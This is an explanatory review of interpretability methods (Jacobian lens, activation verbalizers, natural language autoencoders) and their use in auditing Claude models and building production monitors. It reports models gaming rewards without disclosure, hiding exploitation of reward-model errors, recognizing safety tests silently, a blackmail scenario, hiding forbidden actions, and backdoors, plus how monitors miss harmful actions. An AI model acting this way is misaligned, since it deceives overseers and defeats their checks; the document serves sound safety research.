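Anthropic researchers introduced a simpler tool in 2026, the Jacobian lens, which turns the activations at a middle layer into a list of words. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a computation changes when each input changes slightly. The lens averages these tables over many token positions and uses the average as a fixed linear map from activations to word scores. It then lists the words with the highest scores. For example, if a layer has two activations and the averaged table has the entries 2 and −1 for the word "rabbit", activations of (3, 1) give "rabbit" a score of 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5.

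A few unusual positions can distort the average. If three positions give an entry of 2 and a fourth gives 14, the average is 5. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a refinement from October called the J++ lens. It groups similar activations, fits a separate table to each group, and combines the tables with learned weights. The weights mostly discard the groups that give poor readings. The result is still one linear map per layer. In preliminary tests, it was better than the original at revealing the intermediate results a model used in its reasoning.

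A fixed linear map can fabricate much less than a language model can, but if it lists "cat" and "room", people still don't know whether the cat is in the room. A verbalizer can express the whole statement, but the same flexibility lets it produce statements that the activations don't support.

### Reading the model or reading its input

A verbalizer might recover the input text from the activations and then answer as any reader of that text would. If so, it would be a version of the observation-based map, and people could get the same answers without looking inside the target. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tested this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025). They call information privileged if it is available from a model's internals but not from its inputs and outputs.

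Li and colleagues examined two methods. Patchscopes inserts activations into a language model without special training, and Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) is the training method introduced with LatentQA. In one example, the target read a short text about the United States, and the verbalizer had to name the country's currency from the target's activations. For comparison, they gave the text and the question to an ordinary copy of the same model, with no activations. The table shows average accuracy over six kinds of fact.

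| Model | LIT (per cent) | Patchscopes (per cent) | Text only (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64 | 38 | 64 |
| Ministral 8B | 61 | 27 | 68 |

Access to the activations gave no advantage. Li and colleagues then trained another model to rebuild the input text from a layer of activations, and answered the questions from the rebuilt text. This method scored 82 per cent on the currency questions, compared with 79 per cent for LIT. The activations therefore retain enough of the text to explain most of the verbalizer's success.

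A fair test needs facts that the target knows and the verbalizer doesn't. Li and colleagues invented people, gave them favorite foods, sports and so on, and trained only the target on their biographies. LIT named the right country for 72 per cent of these people, but it could guess the country from the name. When Li and colleagues shuffled the facts to remove that clue, accuracy fell to 3 per cent. When they also made up the countries and foods, both methods scored zero on everything.

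They then reversed the setup, training the verbalizer but not the target on the made-up facts. A faithful verbalizer should have failed to answer questions about them, but LIT gave the "right" answer in 12 to 45 per cent of cases, depending on the kind of fact. The target's activations contained the person's name, and the verbalizer supplied the rest, either from its own training or by guessing among a few possible answers.

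Karvonen and colleagues repeated the shuffled version of this test with activation oracles. Accuracy was about 14 per cent for open models and 35 per cent for Claude Haiku 3.5, while untrained open models scored about 5 per cent. The oracles had no other source for these facts, so they recovered some privileged information. When asked directly, the targets answered over 80 per cent of open-ended questions correctly, so the oracles missed most of what the targets could report. Some of the missing facts may not have been in the activations, because the prompt contained only a name.

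Li and colleagues suggest two kinds of test for future tools. One uses facts that only the target has learned, for example because its training data is more recent. The other uses inputs to which the target and the verbalizer would respond differently, and checks whether the verbalizer's answer changes when it receives the target's activations. The second test is closer to the hacked camera case, in which the AI's own model and a person's conclusion disagree.

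Natural language autoencoders have a partial defense against this criticism. The verbalizer isn't given the text, and its description is under 500 tokens long, so it can't copy out a long input. Training also rewards it for anything that helps rebuild the activations, including things that a reader of the text wouldn't guess. But its training begins with another model's summaries of the text, which are observation-based descriptions by design. The main training has to move it away from these, and nobody has measured how far it does.

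### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used these autoencoders to investigate Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language, and these cases gave the clearest evidence that the descriptions contained privileged information. One prompt that mentioned vodka got a reply in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the reply was still in Russian when the auditors changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five such conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions mentioned the eventual language well before the reply and hardly mentioned any others.

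The auditors suspected faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. A person who read only the English prompt would have had little reason to think of Russian.

In another case, Opus 4.6 had to use a tool to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491. The auditors had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. According to the descriptions, it relied on an answer it had worked out in advance. The descriptions are weak evidence by themselves, since anyone who reads the problem can work out 491. The auditors confirmed the explanation with an attribution graph. In the graph, an item for "ends in 91", computed before the tool ran, outweighed an item for "ends in 92".

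Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested descriptions by editing them. They asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number while its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. In the description at one token, they changed "rewarded" to "penalized". They then rebuilt activations from the original and edited descriptions and added the difference to the model's own activations. Odd answers became more common, and a random change of the same kind had less effect. The model's behavior in this test was fragile, and the result didn't appear to replicate on the public version of the model. A similar edit for the rhyming poem, from "rabbit" to "mouse", changed the rhyme about half the time.

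### Does the model suspect a test?

Safety tests are less informative if a model behaves well only because it recognizes them. To find out whether Opus 4.6 recognized tests without saying so, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated descriptions of its activations at 50 random tokens in each response, and flagged the response if any description referred to a test. They flagged 4 per cent of ordinary coding sessions, and all the flagged sessions turned out to be conversations about designing tests. The rate was above 5 per cent in ten of 16 sets of test questions. In seven of those ten, the model never expressed suspicion in its output.

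Nobody can observe what the model "really" believed, so they checked whether the rate moved in the expected direction under three changes:

- It was generally higher on tests than on real use.
- It fell, or stayed the same, when they rewrote test questions to look more realistic.
- It rose when they added a direction for "this is a test" to the activations, and fell when they subtracted it.

An observation-based verbalizer would also pass the first two checks, because a person can tell an exam question from a casual request. The third check is better evidence because it changes the activations directly. But a verbalizer might detect a direction that researchers added and still miss a suspicion that arises on its own.

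The autoencoder clearly missed information in one scenario, which gave Opus 4.6 a chance to blackmail an engineer. The model sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, and the autoencoder flagged fewer of these responses than simply reading the output did. Sampling only 50 tokens from a long response explains part of this. But the descriptions omitted the suspicion even at tokens right beside the words that expressed it.

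### Finding a planted objective

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried the autoencoder on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Its training included documents about a fictional Oxford study that listed 52 preferences of reward models, which score an AI's answers during training. One was a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these preferences and hide that it was doing so.

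AI agents with access to the autoencoder could discover that the model internally represented its behavior as exploiting errors in reward models, even when they couldn't search its training data. Agents given a sparse autoencoder instead found individual habits, such as the one involving chocolate, but not the idea that connected them. The result depended on the layer, and an autoencoder trained on a later one described specific habits without mentioning reward models.

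The verbalizer had started as a copy of the misaligned model, so it had also learned about the fictional study. Li and colleagues showed that a verbalizer can report its own knowledge instead of the target's. This makes little difference to an auditor who wants to know what a model has learned, because the two share the same knowledge. But it matters for the claim that the model was drawing on the study when it added chocolate to a recipe.

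### Monitors in production

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team changed direction. The team had long aimed to break networks into understandable parts and explain how those parts interact to produce behavior. A complete account has proved difficult. Translating activations into text has been easier, and tools that do this are now the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on systems people are using. The team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. It now prioritizes work that could help with safety within about 18 months.

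These tools are urgently needed partly because developers currently learn a lot from the reasoning that models write out before they answer, and that reasoning may be becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems than earlier Claude models without writing its reasoning down, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than its predecessor's. Anthropic also needs to explain incidents in which its models attacked real systems or tried to hide forbidden actions, which often requires knowing what the model was representing when it acted.

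A natural language autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for every token it describes, so monitoring every token this way is impractical in conversations longer than about ten thousand tokens. Probes need far less computation, and Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that they can detect, in real time, when a model is cheating to get a high score. *Technical primer* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood, and warns that some of the most useful ones could get worse as AI develops.

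### Google DeepMind's change of direction

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems the team can work on directly and measure its progress on. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda gave two experiences as reasons for the move.

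The first was Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which initially seemed never to misbehave in safety tests because it had learned to recognize them. The researchers took the difference between the model's activations on a prompt about a test and on a prompt about a real user. Subtracting this difference from the model's activations made its behavior more realistic. Detailed reverse-engineering had contributed almost nothing to this simple method.

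The second was the team's own work on sparse autoencoders in 2024. The team spent months improving reconstruction scores without learning whether the autoencoders were useful. When it switched to practical tasks, it found that they were good for suggesting unexpected explanations but did worse than simple probes when researchers already knew which concept they wanted. Nanda concluded that research needs objective tasks that stand in for the real goal, and that the team should check its progress against one after about two weeks of open exploration. On this view, proving that a model contains no deception is too narrow a goal for the field, and helping to find out why a model did something suspicious is more achievable.

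### The case for fuller reverse-engineering

Other researchers still want the complete account. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering*, part of an overview of AI safety research, estimates that 100 to 200 full-time-equivalent staff work on it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that without understanding a model's mechanisms, people can't meaningfully predict harmful behavior and will struggle to rule it out. A verbalizer doesn't solve this problem, because it is itself a large network that nobody fully understands.

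Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept much of this. Their tool can't show which part of the activations led to a statement, or what algorithm the model is running. A model may also be unable to put some information into words. For example, a model with an implanted backdoor, which makes it misbehave when its input contains a secret trigger, may be unable to state the trigger even though other methods can detect it.

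Cammarata argues that the field gave up too early on studying neurons and circuits directly. If most neurons have one main function, researchers don't need a second model to untangle the network first. They could study the neurons and circuits directly and have large numbers of AI agents run the experiments. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI's chief executive paid particular attention to this work while his company discussed buying or partnering with Goodfire. The proposal is a plan for getting a complete account of a network, but it hasn't yet produced one for any large language model.

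### What a useful but fallible translator proves

A tool for suggesting explanations can be useful even if it is wrong most of the time, because people check each suggestion before they act on it. In the Russian case, a few correct descriptions were enough to lead the auditors to the right part of the training data. This is evidence that a partial mapping between activations and human concepts exists and that training can find it. But we can't infer much from it about how often the descriptions are correct, because auditors write up the leads that worked.

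Monitoring is harder, because nobody checks the cases the monitor doesn't flag. Suppose a monitor catches 90 per cent of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones, and that one action in 10,000 is harmful. In a million actions, it catches 90 harmful ones, misses 10, and raises about 10,000 false alarms. Catching the 90 may justify reviewing the false alarms if no other safeguard would have caught them, but an action that isn't flagged may still be harmful.

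The 90 per cent figure would also have to come from harmful actions that people had identified by some other means. A developer can't assume that it holds for actions that would fool those people, as in the case of the hacked camera.
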